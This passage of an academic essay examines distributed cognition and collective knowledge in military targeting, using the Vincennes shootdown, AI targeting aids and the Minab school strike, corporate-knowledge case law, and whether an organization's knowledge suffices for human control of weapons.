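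In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, Giere applies this to Hutchins's navigation team and concludes that only the navigator, and perhaps an assistant, knows the ship's position until they tell others. In the same chapter, he responds to Karin Knorr-Cetina, a sociologist who studied particle physics experiments with hundreds of staff and concluded that the experiment itself was the knower. Giere thinks she looked for an unusual knower because she assumed that every piece of knowledge needs a knower. Scientists can instead say "these experiments indicate that p", and individuals can then learn the result in the ordinary way.

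Giere also offers a test for what belongs to such a system. A particle accelerator in Indiana may run on coal from Montana, but the mine is not part of the system, because the coal only makes a result possible and doesn't affect which result the physicists get. A computer in Montana that processed the data would be part of it. By this test, the targeting system includes the people who labeled a classifier's training pictures but not the people who charge the drone's battery.

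### Vaesen: then there are two systems, not one

Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, argues that Giere cannot have a distributed cognitive system and keep all the knowledge in people's heads. Suppose that Hubble's overall job is to produce knowledge, and break the job into steps:

1. The telescope captures data.
2. Satellites send the data to Earth.
3. Computers put the data into a form that people can read.
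4. Someone turns the data into knowledge, by interpreting and endorsing them.

In a real system, no part does the whole job alone, just as no single part of a watch keeps time. But if only people can know things, all the knowledge comes from step 4, so that step amounts to the whole job. The other steps then belong to a separate system that produces data for a scientist. This is the traditional picture of a thinker with an instrument, which Giere had set out to replace. Vaesen thinks a consistent supporter of distributed cognition should either treat people and devices alike and accept that devices can know things, or weaken "knowledge" to mean only data. Until somebody shows that one of these options explains science better, Vaesen would keep the traditional picture.

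One answer is that the astronomer could not do step 4 without the first three. Vaesen replies that depending on something does not make it part of the mind, since people also depend on food to think and sunlight to see. Giere's test rules out food, which keeps an astronomer going without affecting what the astronomer concludes, but it rules out sunlight less clearly.

Giere (2011), in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, replied that Vaesen had misread the principle of treating people and devices alike, and that Giere himself rejected the principle anyway. Rhee (2017), in *Can Scientific Cognition Be Distributed?*, finds this reply inadequate. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021), in *Cognición distribuida*, are more sympathetic. On their reading, Giere's account gives people no special place in how a system produces a result and sets them apart only as the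 ones who have beliefs.

But Consiglio and Martínez Manrique also think Giere needed a better argument than everyday usage for denying minds to groups. They describe a proposal by the philosopher Bryce Huebner, who would credit a group with a mind only if no central decision-maker collects and uses all its information. The European particle physics laboratory CERN meets this condition, but a staff that reports everything to one commander does not. An army would thus come closer to having a mind of its own as its commander decided less, which supporters of human control would not welcome.

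Much of the dispute depends on how one defines the system's task. Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, points out that one can call a system distributed cognition only after specifying its task, and that the same system may qualify under one description of the task but not another. If Hubble's task is to make accurate images, people and machines plainly share it. If its task is to produce knowledge, and only people can know, Vaesen's division into two systems is hard to avoid. The division is useful for weapons whichever philosopher is right, because it separates a failure to gather facts from a failure to turn them into something a person knows.

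### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the captain's decision to fire.

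The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many objects by radar and combines the results with other data. The Aegis tapes show the airliner climbing steadily. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put its altitude at more than 13,000 feet when the ship fired. But about half a minute before the decision to fire, the ship's tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, gives the reported rate as 1,000 feet per mile.

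The coordinator had estimated an earlier altitude of 11,000 feet. If the descent had begun 12 miles out, the aircraft would have been at about 8,000 feet when the captain gave the order, with the aircraft nine miles away. That is some 5,000 feet too low, and the aircraft was actually climbing. The error persisted after the attack, when Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

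The correct altitude was available on small readouts at the consoles. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had one directly in front of him but passed on the coordinator's reports without checking the readout. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain usually left the readouts to operators who were better trained to use them, and he was mostly watching the gunboats. The large screens he used could not show altitude in real time.

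Aegis may also have contributed to the mistake when it combined data from two ships. Each object it follows has a track number, and the frigate USS Sides was tracking the airliner too. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the Vincennes's captain asked for an update on track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of track 4474, but by then the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet and was following the airliner under the Sides's number, 4131.

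Crist attributes the coordinator's reports to stress. He cites two medical officers who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening misperceive whatever does not fit. He also argues that the coordinator cannot have been reading from the console, because it would have shown a climb. That assumes the console was set to the right track. Anyone who had called up 4474 would have seen a real descent. *The Vicennes incident* examines the swapped track numbers as one possible explanation. Crowe conceded that the investigation had not reconciled the reports with the tapes. The two explanations are compatible, since someone could have correctly read the wrong aircraft's data and stress could then have kept anyone from checking it.

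The crew may have identified the aircraft as an F-14 through a similar mix-up. An operator had queried the aircraft's identification device and received a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator had to move the equipment's search area by hand to follow the target but had left it over Bandar Abbas, so the code may have come from a military aircraft there.

The altitude's effect on the decision is uncertain. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles, but Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

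### Did the ship know?

On Giere's view, the ship's equipment determined that the airliner was climbing, but nobody who took part in the decision knew it. In Vaesen's terms, the ship captured the data and delivered them to the consoles, but failed at the step where a person turns them into knowledge. The delivery was also imperfect, because a single altitude doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare two readings.

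If devices can know things, the Vincennes can be said to have known that the aircraft was climbing. Vaesen notes that even a philosopher with strict standards would probably grant that a computer knows something in the weak sense of carrying correct information. In that sense, both the ship and its data tapes knew about the climb.

A bolder version holds that a device can become part of its user's mind. The usual example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Giere accepted that Otto and the notebook form one cognitive system but denied that the notes are literally Otto's beliefs. Hiller and Randall also hesitate to treat a shared computer as part of officers' minds, because it is unclear whose mind it would be part of. The Vincennes is a good reason to share their doubts. When the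 captain fired, Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing, but his own officers had just told him it was descending. If Aegis had been part of his mind, he would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

Hiller and Randall prefer to count the device as part of the group, like the central computer in their police example. By analogy, the Vincennes knew about the climb as long as a console showed the right number.

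But Hiller and Randall's account also requires the group's arrangements to be working properly. A warship tracks an approaching aircraft's altitude largely so that its captain can decide whether to shoot. The captain had been receiving the airliner's correct altitude until it was about 15 miles away. If the arrangements include the coordinator and the air-defense adviser, they broke down, and the ship stopped knowing about the climb in the last half minute. If they end at the console, they worked perfectly. The account doesn't settle where they end. Magnus's point about tasks applies here too, because keeping an accurate record of altitudes is a different task from making sure that the captain has the right one, and the passengers' safety depended on the second.

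Another captain, David Carlson of the Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner because he saw a gradual climb and no sign of an F-14's electronic emissions. The Vincennes's captain had tactical command of the Sides, so someone in the same chain of command had identified the aircraft correctly. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. He trusted the other ship's software, but the officers there were not reading its data.

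### What targeting aids combine and what they show

The decision aids that armies now use combine far more than radar tracks. Bode distinguishes three uses for them: describing a situation by gathering data from separate databases and sensors, looking for patterns in past data to estimate what will happen next, and recommending a course of action. Maven, which suggested targets for the campaign against Iran, did all or most of this.

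A program that merges sources has to decide which records concern the same object before it can rank targets. The error with track numbers on the Vincennes happened at this step. The program then estimates what the object is and how much it matters. The user may see only a point on a map, a label, and a score or a place on a list, and can hardly tell from these how the program reached them.

A score can be badly wrong even if every source is accurately described. Suppose that one in ten buildings of a certain kind is a weapons store, and that an informant is four times as likely to report a store when the building is one as when it is not. One report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. If an aid finds three such reports and treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and gets 64:9, or about 88 percent. But if all three repeat one informant,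 the correct figure is still 31 percent. An officer who sees only "88 percent" cannot detect the mistake, and seeing "three sources" may make the officer even more confident. Something similar happened among people on the Vincennes, where three others on watch supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently.

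Bode observes that AI systems' data and results usually lack the context needed to understand how people behave, and that these systems tend to give an answer where a person might admit to not knowing. If one program's output becomes another's input, several programs may separate an officer from anything a person saw.

Bode concludes that people and machines share agency, meaning the capacity to decide and act, and that how much each contributes depends on how they work together in a given setting. This goes further than Giere (2006), who says in *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* that people are the only agents in such systems. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Bode also wants people to keep responsibility and make the important choices. But Bode's wording draws attention to how an aid shapes a decision before anyone approves it. For example, an officer may choose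 from a list of ten targets after the program has already excluded everything else.

Bode suggests that armies map where people and machines make the effective choices. A larger role for machines may be less troubling in processing data than in proposing targets. This seems right as a rough guide, although the two are hard to separate. Counting one informant three times is a data-processing mistake that moves a building up the list of targets.

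### How one would tell whether officers check

In her brief, Bode warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Psychologists have studied this bias for decades, and research that Bode cites finds that it grows under pressure. Officers with too much data and too little time may also accept a result because they cannot examine it. But the brief is a policy argument and does not measure how often officers accept the output of the aids now in service or catch its mistakes.

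The share of proposals that officers approve would not answer this. Suppose an army tests two officers on the same 200 proposed targets, 20 of which the testers know to be wrong, and each officer approves 180. One rejects exactly the 20 wrong targets. The other rejects 20 more or less at random, which on average would catch only two of the wrong ones. Both have a 90 percent approval rate, though only the first is checking the proposals. Testers therefore have to plant known errors and count how many each officer catches.

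Even the better officer's result would be limited evidence. By the method used for the munition's certificate, an officer who catches 20 errors out of 20 could still miss up to about 14 percent of such errors in the long run, at 95 percent confidence. The test would also have to match the workload of a real campaign, since someone who catches every mistake with ten minutes per target may catch few with 30 seconds.

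Such a test should include cases in which the software is right and a colleague is wrong. The Vincennes's officers would have done better to trust their software more, or at least to look at what it showed. Warnings about automation bias can obscure such cases by giving the impression that people should trust machines less.

### What the person at the screen must grasp

Giere holds that a scientist who knows something through the Hubble telescope must also know that the system produces such results reliably. An officer who relies on a program needs some grounds for trusting the particular result, as does a commander who relies on a tester, and a high score is not enough.

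The officer should at least know which object the result is about. "Descending" was a true answer to the captain's question about track 4474, but it misled him because he was thinking of another aircraft. The officer should also know how old the information is, whether sources that agree are really separate, and under what conditions the program tends to fail. At Minab, an officer who approved the target could have understood the targeting software perfectly and still not have known what the building was, because the entry for it was out of date.

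An astronomer can spend months on such questions, while the Vincennes's captain had less than a minute once the aircraft was within ten miles. Most of the understanding therefore has to come from earlier training or from the design of the screen. Crowe recommended that the large displays show the captain whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending", so that nobody had to compare numbers. That would probably have helped, but a single word is also more convincing than a column of figures, and the crew would have had less reason to check it if the computer had attached it to the wrong track.

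How much a person must understand also depends on what the program recommends. If planning software advises the grain-truck commander to wait because it predicts about three false identifications, the commander can sensibly wait knowing little more than that such warnings are usually well founded, since a mistaken one causes only a delay. If a program recommends a building as a bombing target, a mistake may kill the people inside, so the officer needs much better grounds for accepting the recommendation. Waiting isn't always safe, though. The captain of the Vincennes believed he might lose his ship if he waited.

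The case for letting software do the knowing is stronger than defenders of human judgment tend to admit. The Vincennes's sensors correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew got this wrong. If the ship's Aegis system had blocked firing on a climbing aircraft in a civilian air corridor, the passengers would have lived, whether or not anyone on the ship knew what the aircraft was doing. Hiller and Randall could reasonably say that such a ship knew enough to hold fire.

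But somebody would have had to choose the rule. Crowe pointed out that air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf and that an attacker might fly in one as a disguise. Aegis also could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, because its designers had left that to human judgment. Better software will be able to do more of this identification. An officer who overrules it because of a shouted report may then be the greater danger, and the officer will need to know when the software is more likely to be right than the people in the room.

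## How law treats knowledge divided among an organization's members

Companies accused of breaking the law often reply that no single employee had all the facts. American courts have therefore had to decide whether a company knows a set of facts when each employee knows only some of them, and two appeals courts gave different answers. The law of war requires the people who plan or approve an attack to check the target, and whether they met that duty depends on the information they could reasonably have had.

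### A bank and its tellers

American law required banks to report, within 15 days, any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 withdrawals at one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he gave a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with one sum of cash of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it.

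Failing to report was a crime only if it was willful, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew of its duty. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew in the course of their work, and also the sum of what they all knew. Under this instruction, if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for having poor internal communications.

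In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, Judge Bownes (1987) rejected the objection, called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", and upheld the conviction. He reasoned that large companies divide knowledge when they divide their operations into small components, and that a company should not be able to plead innocence because no one employee had enough of the information to see what it meant.

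By this standard, the grain-truck army knew about the trucks, the error rate and the dust, and presumably knew what those facts together implied. The standard is close to distributed knowledge in logic, except that it counts only what employees know through their work, so a truck driver's knowledge would not count.

Pooled knowledge was not enough to convict the bank, however. The jury also had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. In judging indifference, the jury could consider the bank's efforts to inform its staff of the law and check that they obeyed it.

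The prosecutors may not have needed to pool employees' knowledge to convict the bank. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed nothing because McDonough was "a good customer". Yet the jury acquitted that head teller, another head teller and McDonough. The verdicts don't show whether the jury relied on pooled knowledge to convict the bank. The case established that a court may pool employees' knowledge, but it is a doubtful example of a bank knowing something that none of its employees knew.

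### A contractor with other clients

In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to advise it on rules for recycling radioactive material. The contract required SAIC to disclose any other work that might bias its advice. SAIC also worked for companies on a project to clean up a nuclear site and recycle its material, and kept billing the Commission without disclosing that work. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law under which contractors who "knowingly" submit false claims must pay three times the damage. The jury found 60 false claims, and the judgment was about $6.5 million.

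In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Judge Tatel (2010) set aside the fraud verdict against SAIC and ordered a new trial because of an instruction to the jury. The trial judge had told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury could therefore have found fraud even if nobody at SAIC was aware of both its contract with the Commission and its other clients, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. Quoting another court, Tatel objected to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who might never have had contact with each other.

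Tatel distinguished the bank case without rejecting it, writing that proof of bad intent there had depended on specific employees. This reading is slightly generous, because the bank's jury could also have relied on organizational indifference. Tatel's more important argument was that Congress had already dealt with companies that keep knowledge in separate compartments, by counting deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge under the False Claims Act. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the government can use that structure as evidence of either, but negligence alone is not enough.

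The criminal case allowed pooling and the civil case did not, but pooling had a more limited role in the criminal case. The bank's prosecutors still had to prove willfulness separately, whereas SAIC's jury could infer the required state of mind from the pooled knowledge alone. The cases also involved different statutes and came from different appeals courts, so the later ruling did not overturn the earlier one.

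The difference could affect a company that makes weapons. Suppose a contract requires a classifier to work in dust. A test engineer knows that the classifier does not, and the clerk who sends the invoices knows what the contract requires, but neither knows both facts. Under the instruction in the bank case, the company knows it is charging for a classifier that breaks the contract. Under Tatel's ruling, it knows this only if someone at the company knew enough, or if the company was reckless or deliberately ignorant in keeping the two facts apart.

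Tatel's approach seems better for finding out what went wrong, because it makes a court examine how test results move through the company. It also preserves the distinction between what a group knows and what it should have known, which Lackey accused Bird of erasing.

### Who must check a target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must first make every feasible check that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but, according to an article in Lawfare, accepts the general rule of precautions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

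The plural, like the UN draft's phrase "those responsible", leaves open how these people divide the work. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis of the Minab strike, holds that targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander share the duty and cannot leave it entirely to the intelligence agency that supplied the data. Article 57 less clearly covers an analyst who writes a report but has no part in choosing targets.

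States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, not everything physically possible. Just Security likewise lists the operational setting, time and resources as factors. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide can check much less than a staff that has had a building on its target list for years. The duty also continues after approval. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a March 2026 statement, notes that attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

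The law judges commanders by what they could have known at the time. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them from all sources. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted by Lawfare, similarly allows an attacker to treat a school as a military target only if the "available information evaluated in good faith" indicates that it is one.

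### Whether a file in another office is "available"

Neither standard specifies how far a commander must search for information. On a narrow reading, information is available only if the people planning the attack could obtain it with ordinary effort and had some reason to try. This reading has the awkward result that commanders are responsible for less when their army keeps worse records.

Read broadly, "available" information includes anything in the military's files, so a state cannot benefit from its own poor record-keeping. But this reading would also make a commander accountable for a report that no reasonable officer would have thought to request, and "available" would mean little more than distributed knowledge.

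American doctrine supports a fairly broad reading. According to Just Security, it requires targeting officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources, and it does not allow them to simply accept an existing label from a database.

The legal review of the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports a narrower reading, at least for criminal charges. The United States had reportedly relied on an outdated map. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. But the committee said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets.

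The two views are compatible if a file in another office counts as available whenever a reasonable system would have delivered it in time, and that seems the most sensible reading. The dust report would count as available, because a reasonable army would ask how well a camera-guided weapon works in poor visibility.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* would similarly extend the duty to verify, arguing that armies that use AI decision aids in targeting must also take precautions to ensure those aids are accurate and reliable. If the same is true of a weapon's classifier, checking the trial results is part of verifying the target.

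### What it takes to convict a person

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. The United States is not a party, but Just Security uses the statute as a guide to how U.S. allies understand war crimes. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence would not be enough. A prosecutor cannot combine information that several people held innocently to establish an intent that none of them had.

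Command responsibility looks like a way around this. Under Article 28 of the statute, military commanders can be guilty of their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test for civilian superiors is stricter, requiring that they knew or "consciously disregarded" clear information, so a general can be guilty in circumstances where a defense minister would not be. Just Security gives the civilian test as the test for commanders.

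The Yugoslavia tribunal used another standard, "had reason to know". Its appeals judges held in 2001 that the information must have been available to the superior, who need not have read it. An unopened report in a commander's in-tray could therefore meet this standard, but an analyst's remark in a tool the commander had never used probably would not.

Neither formula helps much when knowledge is divided, because command responsibility applies to crimes that subordinates commit. If the analyst, the tester and the operator all acted innocently, there was no crime for their commander to discover.

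Dereliction of duty, an offense under Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, fits better. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and willfully or negligently failed to carry it out. They do not have to prove any intent to hit a school. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge for Minab, but it applies only to uniformed members of the military, so a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency could not be charged with it. Prosecutors would also have to identify a particular person who failed, which may be hard if, as Just Security suspects, the failure was systemic.

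### What makes a state responsible

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no single soldier or official had all the facts. Human Rights Watch says a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid China $28 million for the damage, although nobody faced criminal charges.

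States and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake violates the law. Just Security describes the duty to attack only military targets as objective, so bombing a school breaks the law whatever the attackers believed or the state knew. But it adds that the United States treats an attack as lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military.

The American view again raises the problem of information held in another office, because someone has to decide whose belief must be reasonable. If only the approving commander's belief counts, a state could escape responsibility because its analyst's discovery never reached the commander. The separate duty to verify targets partly closes this gap, because a state violates it if its officers fail to make feasible checks, even if the commander sincerely believes that the target is military.

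### Rival readings of Minab

Just Security concluded that the failure to use current intelligence was itself a violation, since the site was fixed and its change of use was publicly visible. The mistake probably occurred in target development, the second of six phases in the American targeting cycle, when officers are supposed to confirm what a target is now. A military lawyer who later reviewed the target using the same outdated label would not have noticed the mistake. However, Just Security thought a war crime was unlikely on the facts known in March, since nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

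Human Rights Watch is less forgiving. It says the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" and treats serious violations as war crimes when individuals commit them recklessly. It wants investigators to ask what those responsible knew and should have known before and during the attack.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarizes the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target and says the mission could have argued more convincingly. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticizes the mission's reasoning, although its author has no doubt that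 the United States committed war crimes somewhere in the conflict.

The mission's finding is about a state, but a criminal court would need a defendant and proof of that person's mental state. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs goes further and lists the strike as the war crime of directing attacks against the school. Under the Rome Statute, that charge would require someone who meant to hit a civilian building, and no published evidence identifies such a person.

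Some of the disagreement comes from missing facts. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack that kills civilians. Two reports published after Just Security's analysis change what is known, if their unnamed sources are right.

The report about the analyst who had noticed changes at the site may matter less than one would expect. New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls Elementary School in Iran* argues that public information alone showed who was in the building. If so, the officers failed to make feasible checks even if the analyst wrote nothing.

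The report that commanders bypassed warnings about old entries is much more damaging. A commander who has read that an entry needs updating can hardly claim a reasonable belief that it is correct. The warnings also make recklessness easier to argue. But they did not single out the school, so a prosecutor would probably have to persuade a court to judge the decision to strike the whole list, not just the attack on one building.

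Just Security reports that there were three missiles and that, after the first, parents received calls saying children were sheltering inside. If American officers learned this before releasing the other two, they had information that apparently nobody in the chain had that morning. If they programmed all three in advance and did not reassess, they may have failed in their duty of constant care toward civilians.

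### Proving that an organization should have known

An investigator who pools an army's information after an attack may show that the army should have known of the danger, but this does not show that anyone knew. The table applies the legal tests to the grain trucks, supposing that the two American doctrines applied to armies and that the munition hit a truck.

| Test | Result for the grain-truck army |
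|---|---|
| Collective knowledge, as in the bank case | It knew the facts, but a conviction would also require willfulness |
| Tatel's test | It did not know, unless it was reckless or deliberately ignorant in keeping the facts apart |
| Duty to verify under Article 57 | Probably breached, because asking about visibility was feasible |
| Intentionally attacking civilian objects | Nobody is guilty |
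| Dereliction of duty | Somebody is guilty only if it was their job to ask about the dust trials or pass on the results |
| State responsibility | Yes if the duty is objective; on the American view, it depends on whose belief must be reasonable |

Both American courts were deciding whether to hold an organization liable. The bank could not use its employees' scattered knowledge to show that it had handled its reports well, nor could an army use the same doctrine to show this about a launch.

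Investigators also know which facts turned out to matter, which the army did not know before the launch. To judge the army fairly, they should ask whether a careful army would have had a procedure for bringing those facts together in time. Suppose the classifier had failed only on trucks painted an unusual shade of green, one tester had seen this once, and the analyst had happened to note the color of the trucks. Pooling this information would have revealed the danger just as clearly, but it would be much harder to say that the army should have known.

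## Whether an organization's knowledge is enough for control

A government that wanted to defend the grain-truck launch could argue as follows:

1. To control an engagement, the controller must know certain facts about the weapon, the target and the surroundings.
2. An organization can know these facts even if none of its members does.
3. The organization that knows them is the one that controls the engagement.
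4. Therefore an engagement can be under control without any single informed person.

The conclusion is only about what is possible, so the government would still have to show that its own army knew the facts that morning. The argument also depends on premise 3 more than one might expect, because premise 1 gives only a necessary condition for control. An army could know everything about a weapon and still not control it, for instance because it had lost radio contact.

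### Control without knowledge

Some philosophers define control without reference to knowledge. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd treats it as the ability to carry out an intention repeatedly and under varying conditions. In one example, a hopeless batter called Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. He did what he intended, but only by luck, because he would probably have missed if the ball had come in an inch lower. Shepherd measures control by the success rate over a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. A darts player who would hit the bullseye in 11 cases out of 100 has control to degree 0.11 over hitting it, and one who would land within five inches of it in 82 cases has control to degree 0.82 over landing that close.

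This measure does not include knowledge. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, argue that acting intentionally does not require knowledge either, because intentional action allows more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge does. A basketball player who makes half of her free throws can make one intentionally, even though she could hardly have known that it would go in.

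The same reasoning casts doubt on premise 1. If an army's launcher has a sensor that prevents it from firing in dust, the army will reliably hold fire in those conditions, even if everyone who knew the reason has retired.

This objection succeeds for facts that somebody has provided for, but the overall success rate can be misleading. Suppose the original army launches on each of 100 mornings, 10 of which combine dust with heavy traffic. Launching is the right decision on the other 90, so the army seems to have a good deal of control, but its success rate on the 10 dangerous mornings is zero. Shepherd's requirement of a well-chosen set of circumstances therefore matters, because success on mostly safe days is weak evidence of control over danger.

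A reliable response also has limits, and someone has to know what they are. For example, the sensor may detect dust but miss smoke. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) distinguishes human control from machine control partly because a human controller understands the nature and limits of their control. It seems best to reword premise 1 to require both a reliable response to certain facts and someone who understands when that response will stop being reliable. A launcher with a sensor can meet only the first requirement, because it cannot understand the limits of its response.

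### What a group needs besides scattered facts

Hiller and Randall argue, against Lackey, that a group can act on a fact that no member is aware of. Even if they are right, premise 2 needs more than members who hold the separate facts. A working arrangement that the army set up to combine those facts must have done so, and the result must be able to affect the launch.

But an army that meets these conditions can usually inform a person easily. If software has found that the classifier will probably mistake three trucks for radars, the army can tell the commander with one line on a screen. Secrecy is a poor reason to omit that line, because "do not launch" reveals almost nothing about the classifier. Premise 2 may well be true, but an army will seldom have a good reason to rely on it.

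Speed is the main exception. In a shorter policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), Miller imagines a warship, with no civilians in the area, under attack by so many aircraft that only a machine can select and engage them in time. Miller does not require a human judgment about each aircraft, but does want people to be able to override the system at any point in the fight. Those people would know what kind of attack it was and that no civilians were nearby, so even in this case somebody would know the situation in outline.

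### The gap between knowing and stopping

Premise 3 combines knowledge and power that different people hold. In the grain-truck army, the tester knows the error rate and the commander can stop the launch. Saying that "the army" had both the knowledge and the power hides this division but doesn't get the error rate to the commander. Similarly, if a passenger sees a cyclist and the driver does not, together they have the information and the brake, but they have no control over what happens to the cyclist unless the passenger speaks up in time.

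A defender of premise 3 can answer that a single person also has parts. A driver is in control of a car even though the eyes detect a cyclist and the foot presses the brake. If messages passed between an army's offices as quickly and dependably as signals pass from eye to foot, it would be fair to say that the army as a whole was in control. This is a good answer, but it makes premise 3 a factual claim that one has to check separately for each army and each kind of fact.

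Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, offer a way to describe what goes wrong when the claim is false. They allow that an organization can be an agent that recognizes moral reasons and acts on them, as Fischer and Ravizza require. An agent has a "control gap" when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. A company can develop one by growing faster than its management structure. Badly aligned roles can also cause one, because information that one member passes on may never reach the others who need it.

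In the grain-truck army, one office recognized the danger of dust and another acted. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would look for the fault among "enablers", the people who set up and maintain the organization, and would probably excuse the people who carried out its work. They suggest that blameless operators and blameworthy enablers are together a sign, though not proof, of a control gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly distinguishes "control misalignments" from epistemic gaps in responsibility. The distinction is useful because an army could keep perfect records of who did what and still be unable to get a warning to its launcher.

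### Joint control and control through planning

Miller agrees that people usually control weapons jointly, since several people cooperate in choosing missions, writing rules and firing. But in Miller's account, the people themselves are the controllers. In the simplest example, an analyst studies drone video and concludes that a man is planting a bomb, and an operator relies on this conclusion and fires. The operator would not fire without the analyst's conclusion, and the analyst would not report it without expecting the operator to act. They share the aim that the man be killed if, and only if, they know what he is doing. Each is morally responsible for the killing, jointly with the other.

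The analyst and the operator divide the work, but the analyst reports the conclusion partly so that the operator will know it too. In a fuller version, a commander connects what the analysts know to what the operators do. Miller's account therefore supports premise 3 less than the phrase "joint control" suggests.

Miller also asks what would change if machines took over both jobs. The machine that fired would depend on the one that identified the man, but the identifying machine would give the same result whether or not anything was going to fire. Miller doubts that the two machines would be doing something together. The grain-truck tester is in much the same position, because the tester filed a report months earlier without any particular launch in mind.

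Miller proposes designing jobs that give people new responsibilities. An army could make the tester responsible for warning units about dust and the commander responsible for asking. Miller also sees possible grounds for making a whole unit criminally liable, which might cover members whose only failure was not reporting others. Such liability would give everyone a strong reason to pass on warnings, but perhaps also a reason to suppress an inconvenient report.

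A two-level account of control, which locates control in both the planning of an operation and the design of the weapon, supports Premise 3 better. The argument for the planning level starts from an ordinary air strike, in which a pilot flies at night in heavy rain to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Other people have supplied the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the choice of bombs, the aim points and the weather forecast. The pilot cannot see the target, a computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the bombs steer themselves. If such a strike is under control at all, most of the control must lie with the military as an organization. Replacing the pilot with an autonomous weapon would then change less than critics fear.

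The account applies the tracking and tracing conditions at the design level. A designer understands how the weapon works, but a commander with an off switch may not. The design and planning levels need each other, since planners might otherwise choose a weapon whose behavior they cannot foresee, and designers might build one that does not fit how armies plan.

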